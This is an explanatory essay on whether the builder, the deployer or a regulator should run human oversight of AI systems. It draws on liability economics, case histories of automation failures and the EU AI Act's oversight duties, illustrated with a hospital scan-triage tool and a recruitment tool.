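# Who should run human oversight of an AI system: the builder, the deployer or a regulator

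## What overseeing an AI system involves, and who could do it

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and can change or stop it when it goes wrong. It addresses the risks that remain after technical precautions. The EU's AI Act requires it for uses classed as high-risk, and many companies promise it in their policies for other uses. The phrase "human in the loop" overlaps much of this meaning, but it causes some confusion because it developed in several fields at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the human is a user who has to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it is a person who authorises a consequential action, and in machine learning it is someone whose answers help train the model. None of these meanings specifies who should choose that person, equip them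 or check on them.

### Six jobs

A hospital might buy software that checks head CT scans for signs of bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologists' reading list. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through an example of this kind. If the software misses a bleed, the patient stays far down the list, and the missing flag may reassure the radiologist who eventually opens the scan. If it raises too many false alarms, the staff learn to ignore it.

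The hospital wants a human to catch these mistakes, which involves six separate jobs. Much of the practical detail appears in the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wrote so that EU institutions could test themselves. The EDPS polices those institutions' own use of personal data.

1. Deciding which outputs need a human. Somebody has to settle whether a radiologist confirms each change to the reading list or the list reorders itself, and how long a low-ranked scan may wait before a person looks at it anyway. For decisions with heavy consequences the EDPS recommends more than one reviewer, each working independently.
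2. Building the display, the override and the stop control. The radiologist needs to see what the software reacted to, perhaps a highlighted region and a probability score, and needs a quick way to overrule it. A poor display does harm of its own: highlights can mislead, and scores can suggest more certainty than the software has earned.
3. Choosing, training and empowering the overseer. The checklist includes practice on known failure cases, a job description that states the power to override, a cap on the workload of each shift, and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.
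4. Running the reviews. Radiologists compare the software's flags with the image, the patient's history and earlier scans, case by case. Senior staff look at weeks of results together, for patterns that no single case reveals, such as worse performance on one group of patients.
5. Checking whether the reviews catch errors. A radiologist who agrees with the software every time may have a very good tool or may have stopped looking. To tell which, the EDPS suggests slipping simulated errors into the work, sampling the logs (10 percent is its example) and testing from time to time how people decide without the software.
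6. Setting and enforcing a minimum. Somebody has to say how good is good enough and have the power to act when a hospital or a supplier falls short. In the example that Gaube and colleagues give, regulators can order retraining, restrict the tool's use or withdraw its certification.

An organisation can do some of these jobs and still have no working oversight. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help each person got. Client advisors had formal authority to override the sorting, but the service had not empowered them to use it. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from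 above.

The EDPS checklist treats a system's need for frequent human intervention to work properly as a defect, and advises against putting the system into use until the defect is fixed.

Only part of this work is oversight in the strict sense. In the summer of 2025, researchers in computer science, psychology, law, ethics and design agreed on a working definition at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Oversight of AI, can it work?* reports that oversight requires one or more natural persons, systematically prepared and in a position to act, who consciously monitor the system's operation and intervene where necessary to substantially reduce the AI's risks. On this definition, the radiologist at the screen is overseeing, but the manager who wrote the training course is not. The seminar's formal report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer,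 Dachselt and colleagues, treats training, design and working conditions as "enablers", which oversight needs in order to work but which are not themselves oversight. The dispute over builder, deployer and regulator is mostly about these enablers, because it concerns who administers oversight, and that involves more than monitoring the system and intervening.

The word "substantially" in that definition implies a threshold, and the seminar's working group on law concluded that any threshold for sufficient oversight requires a normative judgement. An engineer can count how many bleeds both the software and the radiologist miss, but deciding how many are acceptable requires such a judgement. The minimum standard therefore need not be set by whoever does the counting.

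### Who could do them

Four kinds of organisation could run oversight. The builder develops and supplies the system, and is called the "provider" in EU law and often the "developer" in American laws. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, like the hospital here, or a bank or employer elsewhere. A general regulator is a public body whose AI rules cover many sectors. A sector regulator supervises one field, whether or not it involves AI, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices. The overseer is an individual, usually employed by the deployer, though oversight doesn't require that.

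Nearly every job could fall to more than one of them.

| Job | What the builder could do | What the deployer could do | What a regulator could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which outputs need a human | Fix it in the product's defaults | Write a local rule | Write a rule for a whole class of uses |
| Build the controls | Put them in the product | Demand them in the contract, or add its own | Make them a condition of sale |
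| Choose, train and empower the overseer | Supply training, or staff a control room itself | Appoint staff and protect their time | Set qualifications |
| Run the reviews | Review remotely for its customers | Review in-house or hire a contractor | Inspect selected cases |
| Check the reviews | Compare error patterns across customers | Plant test cases and sample logs | Audit |
| Set and enforce a minimum | Write conditions into the licence | Adopt an internal policy | Make binding rules and punish breaches |

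One organisation can also hold two roles. A hospital whose own staff write the ranking software is both builder and deployer, as was Uber when it tested its self-driving cars on public roads. A regulator can also become a deployer. Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, normally oversees exam grading, but in 2020 it used an algorithm to standardise school grades itself, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS recounts that the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm and was presented with non-disclosure agreements, and that Ofqual's own external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

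### Gate and switch

How much an overseer can prevent depends on their place in the process. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define that place with a causal test, which is whether the process would have produced an output without the human. If it would not, the human is in the loop and works as a "gate". If the system produces outputs by default and the human can prevent, modify or override them, the human is on the loop and works as a "switch".

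Small design choices determine which of the two a person is. On a well-known scale of automation levels from 2000, a computer that acts if the human approves is one step away from a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. Baum and Laux count that step as a change in kind. If the human is absent, the computer that needs approval does nothing, while the one that allows a veto acts anyway.

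The hospital's software can contain both a switch and a gate. If the reading list reorders itself unless a radiologist changes it back, the radiologist is a switch for the ranking. The same radiologist is a gate for the diagnosis, because no report goes out without a radiologist's signature. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the distinction beyond high-risk uses, to people who supervise increasingly autonomous AI in less critical tasks.

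Requiring a person to approve every decision (a gate) is often no safer than having a person who can intervene (a switch), because someone who clicks "approve" without thinking prevents nothing. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for a switch in which the person is prepared and able to intervene. They argue that a person who has to act for the process to run is a component of it and may lack the distance to judge it. Common usage also includes an approver who examines each case. This wider sense better fits the question of who should run oversight, since somebody has to staff and check an approval step just as they would a veto.

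The worry about distance between overseer and user still matters in medicine, where the doctor who uses the software often also oversees it. Baum and Laux offer two remedies. One is a second, structurally independent overseer who looks at patterns across many cases or at compliance with the rules. The other is a design that shows where the doctor's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. A doctor can't supply either remedy alone, because the hospital has to appoint the second overseer and the system's designer has to provide the benchmark.

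Interventions by a switch also differ in their timing, and Baum and Laux distinguish three cases.

- During operation (synchronous): a person can stop or change an output before it takes effect. A batch of results that waits overnight for review still belongs here, because elapsed time does not matter so long as nothing has taken effect.
- Afterwards (asynchronous): a person reads the logs daily or weekly and corrects how the system will behave in future. The decisions in the log stand.
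- In advance (anticipatory): a person sets limits on what the system may do, watches how that works out, and revises them.

Humans may have to control a system in advance when it acts too fast for them to intervene. Emergency braking in a car, for example, is over before a driver could correct it, but a human can still adjust how sensitive the trigger is. Baum and Laux count such a choice as human involvement in the running system only if someone can revise it during the system's life. Otherwise, they consider it ordinary design.

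These timings affect how the builder and deployer divide the work. The builder's period of responsibility runs from the first deployment until the system goes out of service, and covers its design, updates and maintenance. Within that period, the deployer repeats a shorter cycle. The hospital chooses its settings and rules (design), reads scans with the software for a month (use), studies the month's results (inspection), and then changes the settings. The builder remains responsible during inspection and redesign, even though they fall outside the hospital's period of use.

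Suppose the inspection finds missed bleeds on images from one scanner. The hospital can remove that scanner's images from the ranking the same day, but a lasting repair has to come from the builder because the hospital cannot retrain the model. An update from the builder can also arrive in the middle of the hospital's cycle and make the radiologists' training obsolete, which is why the EDPS checklist calls for reviewing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes.

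### What the human is for

A hospital that has settled on a gate or a switch still has to know what it wants from the person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, found that policymakers who require a human rarely say, and they set out nine purposes that such a person might serve:

- correction, whether of plain errors, of results that do not suit the particular case, or of bias;
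- resilience, as a backstop when the system breaks down;
- justification, by giving reasons that make a decision more legitimate;
- dignity, so that a machine alone does not decide a person's fate;
- accountability, so that there is somebody to hold liable or to censure;
- standing in, as visible proof that somebody has done something about the risk;
- friction, to slow the system down;
- being a "warm body", to preserve human jobs;
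- interface, to help people deal with the system.

One person often serves several of the nine purposes at once, and some of those purposes have nothing to do with accuracy. For example, a requirement meant to add friction might succeed because it makes the system worse at its task.

The purpose of oversight determines what powers the human needs. Crootof and colleagues point out that a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, whereas a person who justifies decisions needs insight into how the machine reached them but does not need the power to change them. These requirements bear on who is fit to run the oversight.

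For the scan software, the hospital has the patient, the earlier images and the authority to move a scan up the list, and the builder has none of these on the day. That makes the hospital the natural choice to run reviews meant to correct errors, though access to the case doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch them. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of its findings were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44 percent were still wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap between the two figures is only a rough guide to how much the reviewers helped, but the 44 percent figure shows that the agency wrongly accused many people even with human review.

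Suppose instead that the purpose of oversight is to justify decisions, and a patient's family asks why the scan waited three hours. The hospital can provide a person to answer, but the grounds for the ranking lie in a model that the builder made. Unless the builder has disclosed those grounds in a usable form, even an honest answer is what Crootof and colleagues call a "post hoc rationalization". A hospital could catch errors adequately even if the builder told it very little, because the radiologist can check the ranking against the image. To give adequate reasons, it would need the builder to take part, either voluntarily or because a regulator compelled it.

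### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it, is a problem for all of these arrangements. Researchers have measured it in radiologists, among others. It arises partly because people tend to disregard or never look for evidence against an answer once a computer has offered one. The EDPS cites aviation research in which time pressure made this worse. People also hesitate to contradict a system that handles data they feel unqualified to judge. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, also describes the opposite error of rejecting a system's suggestions on principle, which likewise worsens the combined result of person and system.

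Automation bias can make a formally human decision automatic in practice. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Their agreement does not prove bias, since the tool may often have been right. But it shows that an outsider can learn very little from a human's presence about whether anyone is exercising judgement, so a deployer that reports only that "a human makes the final decision" has not yet shown that its oversight works.

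Warning overseers not to defer too readily to the system is unlikely to be enough, because the builder and the deployer control most of the causes. The builder decides whether the system shows its answer before the overseer has formed a view, and the deployer decides how many cases the overseer must clear in an hour and what happens to someone who wrongly overrides the system.

### The duty to run oversight and the blame for harm

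The duty to run oversight applies before and during use, when somebody must build the controls, staff the reviews and check them. Liability arises after harm, when a court or an employer decides who pays or is punished. The two can fall on different parties. For example, a law might require a hospital to provide trained radiologists but make the system's builder pay if a misleading display causes their oversight to fail.

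In practice, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the machine. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that folds to protect the driver. The person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards, and the notice of which station was steering was in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong one had control. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide. Nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences, and the Navy later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of it.

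In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) give four conditions for an effective overseer: enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. They argue that the first three together are enough for moral responsibility. The captain of the McCain had plenty of formal power but lacked the facts. Overseers seldom create these conditions alone. The builder provides most of the controls and information, while the deployer provides time, authority and freedom from reprisal, so an organisation that withholds them has little ground to blame the overseer.

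Involving a human more closely can make blame harder to assign. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) compares arrangements in which the human can only stop the machine with ones in which human and machine pass the work back and forth many times. The back-and-forth reveals more of how the system reached its result, because each question to the human exposes an intermediate step. But it also mixes their contributions, which makes it harder to say afterwards whose decision it was. A legislator who wants both explanations and one person to answer for the outcome may have to accept less of each.

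## Builder or deployer: the reasons for each

In 2023 the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, asked the public who should be accountable for AI systems. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) finds good reasons in the replies for holding builders accountable and for holding deployers accountable. It concludes that they must share responsibility, but leaves others to decide how to divide the work. A hospital and its software supplier could both accept that conclusion and still each expect the other to catch the bleeds that the software misses. The arguments for builders and for deployers support giving them different jobs, so considering the arguments separately helps to divide the work.

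### The argument for the builder

The argument for the builder rests on four premises.

1. The builder knows most about how the system fails. It chose the training data, ran the tests and hears complaints from every customer. A hospital that finds one missed bleed a month can hardly tell a pattern from bad luck, but a builder that collects such reports from fifty hospitals can.
2. The builder controls the interface, and so decides what an overseer can see and how fast they can act. More staff won't give a radiologist a confidence score that the software does not produce.
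3. The builder pays for a fix once, and every customer benefits. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that one central design change can spare all users the cost of being constantly careful, which is huge when added up.
4. The builder responds to the threat of having to pay. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that consumers do not, partly because of cognitive biases. The same seems likely of a clinician with automation bias, who has not weighed the risk of trusting the software and so won't weigh it differently when the penalty rises.

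If all four hold, it is a mistake for the law to concentrate on the clinician's decision. Segal (2026) criticises American tort law, the law of compensation for harm, for this mistake. Segal argues that in cases on medical AI, self-driving cars and credit algorithms, courts examine the discretion of the person at the end of the process and neglect the organisation that controls the training data, the model's design and the monitoring.

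The main difficulty is that a builder cannot foresee every use. NTIA notes that some risks appear only after deployment, and that deployers may retrain a system or use it for something the builder never intended. A hospital might run software on children's scans when the builder had tested it only on adults'. Htin wants builders to carry heavy duties but concedes this point in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article for the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest. The article adds that evidence of failures may be in the deployer's internal logs or covered by non-disclosure agreements, so that the builder never sees it. Deliberate misuse is even harder for a builder to deal with. The LessWrong essay observes that users can refrain from malice with almost no effort, whereas a builder has to defeat in advance an opponent who can study the defence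 and adapt to it.

This weakens the first premise most. It also weakens the third, because a central fix suits the typical customer and may not suit an unusual one. It doesn't weaken the second. The builder may not know that a hospital is scanning children, but it still decides whether the screen can warn that an image looks unlike anything in the training data.

Htin proposes that deployers report serious failures and near-misses to a central database, much as the US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of harm from drugs. Once a type of failure appeared there often enough, no builder could still call it unforeseeable. A software update costs far less than a recall of cars, so the law could fairly require builders to fix the problem quickly.

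### The argument for the deployer

One reason for the deployer to run oversight is that the hospital knows who is in the scanner and what a three-hour delay could do to that person, while a builder with fifty customers knows only the average case. The hospital also employs the radiologist, so it controls the workload and how anyone who overrules the software is treated. And it can stop using the software immediately, without waiting for the builder to agree that there is a problem. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told the NTIA that regulators should focus on deployers, who "make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society".

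However, the deployer cannot see inside the system. Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys a tool because it detects tumours from pixel patterns that no human eye can pick out. If the hospital then tells a clinician to verify each result, the clinician can't do it. The effort needed for that precaution "approaches infinity", in Htin's phrase, and a court may hold nobody liable for failing to take it.

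That objection is decisive against relying on a clinician to judge whether a particular flag is wrong when it appears, but it is much weaker against other kinds of oversight. The hospital can compare a year of flags with later biopsies and withdraw the tool if its record is poor, without understanding how the model works. And many systems, including the bleed detector, produce output that a trained person can check.

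Neither the builder nor the deployer controls everything that can go wrong. Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of human-machine arrangements into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface between human and machine, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. The builder has the most control over the machine and the interface, the deployer has the most control over the workflow, and both influence human failures such as fatigue and automation bias. A law that made one organisation responsible for all oversight would hold it accountable for failures that only the other could fix.

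How much responsibility the builder should bear depends partly on how well users judge the system. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a user who takes an algorithm's advice and a manufacturer who chooses how accurate to make it. When the user judges the algorithm's accuracy correctly, the best rule in the model puts all the liability on the user. When the user overestimates it, moving some liability to the manufacturer can help, because it reduces the profit the manufacturer can make from misplaced trust and can lead the user to put more effort into their own judgement. Researchers have often found automation bias, so overestimation looks like the more realistic case for most high-stakes tools.

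### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, proposed in 1970 that courts should put the loss from an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. People often invoke this rule to settle such disputes. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia article on the economics of liability, explain the reasoning. Apart from doing justice, accident law should keep the total cost of accidents as low as possible, including the cost of preventing them. If either of two parties could prevent an accident alone, and they could bargain freely beforehand, they would arrange for the one with the lower costs to do it. Strangers usually cannot strike such a bargain, but putting the loss on the party with the lower costs gives that party a reason to prevent the accident.

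A hospital can ask for a better display in its contract with the builder. But a hospital that is one of fifty customers has limited leverage, and the patient, who suffers the harm, takes no part in the negotiation.

Htin applies the rule to AI and assigns responsibility to the builder, arguing that making a model easier to interpret during training costs much less than the extra checking an opaque model shifts onto every user. This is a good argument for making the builder provide interpretable output, but a poor one for relieving the hospital of responsibility, because Calabresi's rule covers accidents that one party's care is enough to prevent. Schäfer and Schönenberger treat accidents where both parties should take care as a separate problem, and the hospital's case belongs there because an uncertainty score prevents very little if nobody is competent to read it.

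### The Learned Hand test

American courts often decide how much care a party owes by using a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The case was about a missing human overseer. In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose from a pier in New York harbour after a tug's crew adjusted the barge's ropes. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and the barge sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak.

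Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He named three variables: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if

B < P × L.

Under Hand's test, a party must take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Hand held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, because the wartime harbour was crowded and tugs were constantly moving barges. He left open whether an attendant had to be there at night, and said that the barge must not become the attendant's prison. The owner could recover only two thirds of the loss from the sinking, which the two other companies involved had to pay.

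Two details of the case apply to AI. The duty belonged to the company, which paid for its employee's absence. And the absence counted only towards the sinking, not towards the barge breaking loose, because Hand saw no reason to think that the tug's crew would have listened if the attendant had protested about the ropes. Similarly, a person overseeing an AI system can't prevent harm if nobody heeds them.

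Hand did not specify whether he meant total costs or the cost of one more precaution. Schäfer and Schönenberger read him in the second way, which makes the test usable where two parties can act. Let x be the care that one party takes and y the care that the other takes. The total to minimise is

c(x) + c(y) + d(x, y),

where c is the cost of care and d the expected harm, which depends on both. At the minimum, each party has added care up to the point where a little more would cost as much as the harm it prevents, given that the other party is also taking the right amount. Their model has an injurer and a victim, but the arithmetic works just as well for a builder and a deployer.

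### An invented hospital

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses diagnostic software on 10,000 cases a year, and one clinician already looks at every case. Even so, 200 cases a year end in a wrong result. Each does 5,000 euros of harm, so the expected harm is 1,000,000 euros a year.

The builder could also add a display that shows how uncertain the software is about each case, which would prevent 40 percent of the harm. It would cost 300,000 euros a year, or 6,000 euros for each of the 50 similar hospitals sharing the cost. Or the hospital could hire a second reviewer for 250,000 euros a year, who would prevent 50 percent. The two precautions together would prevent 80 percent.

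| Precaution | Cost per hospital (euros a year) | Harm prevented (euros a year) | Net gain (euros a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty display (builder) | 6,000 | 400,000 | 394,000 |
| Second reviewer (deployer) | 250,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| Both | 256,000 | 800,000 | 544,000 |

Each precaution passes Hand's test even when the other party has done its part, so the builder's duty and the deployer's duty can be complements. Once the builder's display is in place, the deployer's second reviewer still prevents another 400,000 euros of harm a year at each hospital for 250,000. The display still prevents another 300,000 euros of harm for 6,000 if the reviewer is already there. A court that assigned the duty only to the cheapest cost avoider would pick the builder, whose display prevents far more harm per euro, and would forgo the reviewer's net benefit of 150,000 euros a year at each hospital.

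The display and the reviewer are complements in the everyday sense that both are worth having. Economists usually mean that each makes the other more valuable, but here the reviewer is worth somewhat less once the display exists (400,000 euros instead of 500,000). The display does make the reviewer better at the job, though. At the old rate, a reviewer would catch half of the 120 errors the display leaves, or 60, while the figure of 80 percent implies that the reviewer now catches 80.

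The result depends on how many of the same mistakes the two precautions catch. To be worth the salary, the second reviewer must prevent 50 errors a year beyond those the display prevents. If the display and the reviewer together prevented less than 65 percent of the harm, the hospital would do better with the display alone. The result also depends on hospitals sharing the cost of the display. A hospital that already had the reviewer and paid the full 300,000 euros itself would only break even on the display.

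Splitting losses by a fixed share is no substitute for giving each party its own duty, as the same figures show. Suppose a court split every loss equally between builder and hospital, whatever either had done. With the display in place, hiring the reviewer would prevent 400,000 euros of harm but save the hospital only 200,000, so it would not hire one. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that, in general, both parties take too little care under a fixed split. Making the builder pay for everything also fails, because the hospital would then save nothing by hiring a reviewer. The solution in this example is to require the display from the builder and the reviewer from the hospital, and to make whichever neglects its duty pay for the resulting harm.

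### Htin's division of duties

Htin proposes a division along these lines, in three parts.

Deployers would have to design collaboration between person and machine, and would be negligent if they merely put a human in the loop. Htin's example of useful friction is a sentencing system in which judges enter their own reasoning before they see the risk score, and must reconcile the two if they differ. Deployers would also have to choose systems that show how uncertain their outputs are, and train staff on how those systems fail. American railway rules already require training on the limits of automated train control.

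The builder would have to show that its product is robust and that people can actually oversee it. If the system caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume the builder negligent unless the builder proved it had followed a recognised risk management standard. Texas already protects developers who comply with one such standard, the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

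After release, both the builder and the deployer would monitor the system and report failures. Insurers could add pressure, because a company will adopt a safety measure that costs less than it saves in premiums.

The builder's defence is the weakest part of the scheme. A company can document every step of a risk management process and still ship a product whose screen misleads radiologists, and under this rule the documentation would count in its favour. Evidence that radiologists catch more errors with the product would be better proof. Htin also prefers negligence, which asks whether a party took reasonable care, to strict liability, which makes it pay regardless, arguing that strict liability would discourage innovation and open-source development. Logue prefers strict liability for physical injuries, for both manufacturers and deployers. Courts would then not have to decide what reasonable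 care means for a system nobody fully understands. Liability would still have to be divided between the two companies, and the hospital example shows that a careless split can undo the incentive.

### What if the human cannot do the job?

The reasons so far depend on the reviewer catching errors, which Green (2021) disputes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed that humans keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful".

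Green found little evidence that any of these approaches works. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who signs everything. Discretion often makes matters worse. London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were, and judges in several American jurisdictions overrode recommendations to release defendants, often to the disadvantage of Black defendants. Policies that require meaningful input usually ask for explanations of the algorithm's output, but in experiments explanations led people to trust wrong answers more. However, staff using the child welfare tool did override many of its errors. Green still sees a basic mismatch: agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than the staff, then ask the same staff to spot the bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction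 unaided.

Green also finds that these policies make bad systems look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief called their work "sloppy" and said that facial recognition had not failed, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective faced discipline, while the people who had chosen the system could blame the human who was supposed to check it.

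Green would therefore require an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would publish a written case that the use crosses no moral red line, that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that the algorithm is trustworthy. If it wanted people to oversee the algorithm, it would have to assume that oversight does not work until experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, showed otherwise. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the use. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only after the city council has discussed it in public and voted.

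Giving the duty to an organisation only partly addresses Green's first finding. Making a hospital legally responsible does not make its radiologists more attentive, but the hospital can do things that no individual radiologist can, such as reducing the caseload or making people record a first opinion before they see the machine's answer. Green counts the latter among the promising remedies. The hospital can also test how well its reviewers perform. In the invented example, the claim that a second reviewer prevents half the harm is the kind that Green wants tested before anybody relies on it.

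Hand's test does not answer the second finding, because it covers only how carefully a party carries on an activity, not whether the activity should happen at all. Schäfer and Schönenberger give the example of an activity that brings its owner a benefit of 100, requires precautions costing 80, and still causes harm of 30. An owner who takes all the required precautions is not liable and gains 20, while society loses 10. A builder and a deployer could likewise both take every required precaution with a system that nobody should be using. The hospital calculation omits how many cases the clinicians would get wrong without the software, and that number determines whether to use it. Green goes further, arguing that for some uses, such as police facial recognition, better oversight would only make an unjust practice harder to challenge.

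Justifying the system's use is therefore a separate job. The deployer is the natural choice to write the justification, because it chooses the use, but it should not also judge it. A private hospital has no city council to vote on its software, so some other outside body would have to judge its case, though a regulator can know only so much about a particular ward.

### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) shows that operators can be blamed for failures they had limited control over, even where an organisation is plainly in charge. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and the gauge they relied on was misleading. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe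 and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Even so, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline.

The company that ran the plant was already responsible for it, so giving an organisation a formal duty does not protect its staff from blame. Elish is writing about public perceptions, not legal liability, but warns that these perceptions can enter official accident reports. They may also stop people from using their legal rights by leading them to believe they were at fault.

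Whether a builder can be blamed when human oversight fails depends partly on how its duty is worded. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so any failure after that counts as the pilot's. A builder is protected in the same way if its duty is only to provide a handover or an "override" button, but not if its duty covers how well the person and the machine perform together.

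Elish also describes a case where the manufacturer was blamed. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The technician could learn of the overdoses only from patients' reports of pain. News of the accidents came out almost two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the software. This suggests that good records, and an investigation before anyone is blamed, protect overseers better than a policy stating that the organisation is responsible.

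Moving the duty upwards can also create a larger crumple zone. A small clinic that buys an opaque tool, under a contract saying that a clinician must verify every result, is in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents an article by the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta that offers a way to sort such cases. If the person who signed had no real control, liability does not pass automatically to the deployer or the builder. The court should ask which of them controlled the technical, organisational and decision-making conditions that mattered, and whether those conditions caused the harm. For example, the builder controlled what mattered if the software measured its own uncertainty but the screen left it out, while the clinic was in control if the screen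 showed the uncertainty but the clinician had twenty seconds per case.

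## The EU AI Act: the builder designs the oversight and the deployer staffs it

The EU's AI Act gives the builder and the deployer separate duties and allows fines against either for neglecting its own. In the invented hospital, that kind of division worked better than splitting losses by a fixed share. The Act's strictest duties cover high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment and names targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The duties won't apply to hiring tools until December 2027, so for now arguments about them rest on the law's wording.

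### A hiring tool

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on questions that help builders of AI recruitment tools check their designs against the Act. They divide the recruitment process into five stages. The software extracts facts from CVs and job descriptions, turns them into lists of numbers, scores how closely each applicant matches the job, and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision.

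Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for 40 jobs, and the tool shows its recruiters the top 100. The recruiters are a gate for the people they hire, since nobody is hired without their approval. For the other 1,900 applicants they are at best a switch, because those applicants are rejected unless a recruiter looks further down the list. A strong applicant whose CV the software misread is in the same position as the patient with the missed bleed.

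Discrimination could also go unnoticed here, because a recruiter who reads only the shortlist sees few of the people a biased tool has treated unfairly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after discovering that it marked down CVs that referred to women's activities, reflecting a pattern in its past hiring data.

### What the builder must do

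According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the law as amended in July 2026, the builder must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, so the builder of the hiring tool has to consider the recruiter who simply invites the first ten names.

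The builder can provide for oversight in two ways, and may use either or both. It can build a measure into the product, such as a warning on CVs that the software could not read properly. Or it can identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter read 50 rejected applications a week. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. (A fifth paragraph adds a two-person check for certain biometric systems.)

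Whatever mix it chooses, the builder must supply the system in a way that gives overseers five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For the hiring tool, they might look like this:

- Understanding the system's capacities and limits, and monitoring it for anomalies. The recruiter knows that unusual CV layouts confuse the software, and can see when applicants of one kind stop appearing on shortlists.
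- Staying aware of automation bias. The recruiter remembers that a high rank makes an ordinary CV look better.
- Interpreting the output correctly. A score of 82 may mean that the CV resembles the job description, which is different from an 82 percent chance of doing the job well.
- Disregarding, overriding or reversing an output, or not using the system at all. The recruiter can move somebody up from place 1,400, or read the applications without the ranking.
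- Intervening in the system's operation or stopping it safely. The recruiter can halt the process before rejection emails go out, leaving every application in the queue.

These abilities require more than a person's presence. Baum and Laux argue that a well-run switch under Article 14 may protect people better than the gate that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, appears to require.

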